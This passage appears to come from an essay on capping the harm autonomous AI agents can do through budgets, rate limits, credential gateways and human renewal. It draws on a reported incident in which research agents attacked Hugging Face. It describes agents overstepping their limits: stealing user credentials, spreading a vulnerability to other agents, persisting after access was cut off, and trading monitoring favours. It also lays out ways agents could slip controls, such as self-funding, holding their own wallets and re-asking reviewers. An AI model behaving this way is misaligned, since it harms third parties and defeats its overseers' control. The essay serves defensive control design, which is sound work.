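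An alert by itself doesn't end the delay. OpenAI's monitoring had raised one on 27 June, during an earlier round of the same tests. Staff traced it to the tests but advised that stopping them was unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. An operator who measures D only up to the first alert will underestimate the possible harm.

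The budget's meter can help shorten D. In OpenAI's tests, longer work went with more out-of-bounds behaviour, so an agent that has used half its budget without verifiable progress is a good candidate for a human check. Letting agents report without penalty that a task is impossible would remove one reason to keep searching.

### When one cheap action does the damage

The bound remains valid when h is large, but it is then almost useless to the operator. If an agent can delete a database worth $2 million, h is at least $2 million, and the six-hour bound is at least 80 × $2 million = $160 million.

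Separate limits for different kinds of action give a better bound:

harm ≤ h_1(b_1 + r_1·D) + … + h_n(b_n + r_n·D)

Suppose a bad file edit does at most $5 of harm and a bad email at most $50. The agent can make 20 edits immediately and 10 more each hour, but can send only two emails immediately and one more each hour. Over six hours, the worst case is 80 × $5 + 8 × $50 = $800. Database deletions are banned by setting both their initial allowance and their hourly rate to zero. This works only if the operator identifies the dangerous actions before the agent discovers them.

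The bound assumes that harm adds up action by action, but often it doesn't. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a confidential record and then sends an email outside the company. Either step may be harmless alone. The bound holds only if h is the most harm that an action can add after any earlier actions the agent might have taken.

The value of h is even harder to set when agents share information. On 11 July, one agent told the others about a weakness it had found in Hugging Face's systems. The share of active agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to more than 90%. Sending the message used almost none of the agent's budget, but a small value of h can't account for what hundreds of other agents did with the information.

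### Meters kept by the resource's owner

When an agent uses a resource outside its operator's control, the resource's owner can still meter its use or cut off access. Hugging Face ended the agents' access on 13 July, six days before OpenAI detected the activity. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that when OpenAI asked for the credentials to be revoked, it learned that they already had been.

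An owner's meter covers the first premise where the operator's meter fails, because it works no matter whose agent is using the resource. But it counts use by account, and the account may belong to an innocent person. In July, one agent collected 14 user credentials. If they had belonged to 14 accounts with a limit of $200 a day each, the agents could have used $2,800 a day at the account holders' expense, while the use on each account looked like a busy customer's.

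Cutting off access doesn't make a persistent agent give up. METR describes one agent that assumed the loss of access was a temporary fault and decided to wait, and another that considered creating a new credential. The service's owner therefore has to watch for the agent's return and tell whoever runs the agent. Some owners don't meter use at all, so an agent using a free service without accounts, for example, has no balance to run out of.

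### Credentials held outside the agent

An operator can protect its own accounts by keeping passwords and keys in the gateway. The agent requests an action, and the gateway checks the budget and adds the password or key. The agent never holds one it could copy, pass on or use after its budget ends.

Withholding a shared login from agents doesn't protect keys that other people have left exposed. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI stopped giving new research jobs a login that many jobs had shared. The attack on Hugging Face began less than a week later, using credentials belonging to Hugging Face's users.

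Owners can reduce that risk by making keys expire. If a key lasts one hour and has the same limit as in the earlier example, whoever copies it can take at most 20 + 10 × 1 = 30 actions, even if nobody ever notices, because the expiry time replaces D. However, legitimate software then has to keep requesting new keys, and an agent that can make those requests itself is no longer limited by the expiry.

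### Accounts tied to a responsible person

The policy engine that Kaptein and colleagues describe rejects any agent without a registered owner. If the budget belongs to that owner, an agent can't get a new one by changing its name. The framework also stores a fingerprint of each agent's definition and registers a new version whenever the definition changes. An operator shouldn't attach the budget to that fingerprint, because every edit to the agent's prompt would then start a new budget.

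A named person also gives the victim somebody to call. OpenAI didn't tell Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. But identity checks on accounts might not have revealed this any sooner, because the agents used other people's accounts. The checks work best when they cover the computer sending the request as well as the account it uses.

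Another problem is deciding who keeps the register. Kaptein and colleagues designed theirs for a single organisation and leave open how several could share one, since they would have to agree on trust, liability and what information to exchange. A persistent agent can move to a service that doesn't share the register.

### Renewal by a human

If a person has to approve each renewal, an agent can't collect new allowances just by waiting. Kaptein and colleagues object to relying on approval because a large group of agents produces more requests than people can read, a violation may already have happened by the time anyone looks, and an agent can arrive at the request through a series of steps that each look innocent.

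The first objection depends on how often agents request renewals. If 1,000 agents each need a renewal every two hours and a proper review takes three minutes, the company needs 25 people reviewing at all times. If each agent needed only one renewal a day, seven people working eight-hour days could manage. Budgets therefore have to be large enough to make reviews rare, so each mistaken approval releases more money.

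Persistence creates a further difficulty. Suppose reviewers correctly refuse a bad request 90% of the time, but the agent can ask again and each request gets a fresh decision. The probability that at least one of ten requests succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Strict reviewers would thus probably approve the request eventually. A refusal has to apply to later requests for the same task, and any appeal should go to a reviewer who can see the earlier refusals. The gateway can enforce this by recording refusals under the task, so that they still apply when the agent starts a new session or rewords the request.

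### Agents with their own money

So far the operator has supplied the money. Axios notes that cryptocurrency gives agents a way to take part in the economy, because they can set up businesses, draft contracts and exchange funds. There is little evidence about agents funding themselves. ROME tried to use computing time to produce something it could have sold, but the team doesn't describe it keeping or spending any proceeds.

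Income can make a finite budget last forever. If an agent starts with B, spends c an hour and earns e an hour, its money lasts for

B/(c − e)

hours as long as e is less than c. With $5 and spending of $2 an hour, the agent stops after 2.5 hours. If it earns $1.50 an hour, it lasts 10 hours, and if it earns $2, it never runs out. This is the same difficulty that made planning so hard when actions could produce resources as well as consume them.

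The simplest remedy is to count everything the agent pays out and ignore what it earns. A $5 cap on total payments stops the agent after 2.5 hours whatever its income, and the earnings go into an account it can't spend from. But an agent that buys and resells goods may reach its cap while making a profit. Its operator then has to decide whether to put some of that profit back into the budget, which is another form of human renewal.

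A spending budget works only if every payment passes through the gateway that enforces it. A bank can refuse a transfer, but if the agent alone holds the key to a cryptocurrency wallet, the operator can't block a payment or take the money back. Operators should therefore keep the key out of the agent's reach from the start. Once the agent has sole control of the wallet, only sellers can refuse its payments. A cloud company that verifies its customers can turn the agent away, but one that accepts anonymous payments might not. An agent that rented its own server would still need a language model to run on, so model providers could also refuse it, unless it used a model that anyone can download.

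Agents can also trade without money. METR found a few cases of this in July, including one agent that offered to run a monitoring program for another if the other did the same in return. A spending cap would have counted only the tokens and processor time each agent used to do its part.
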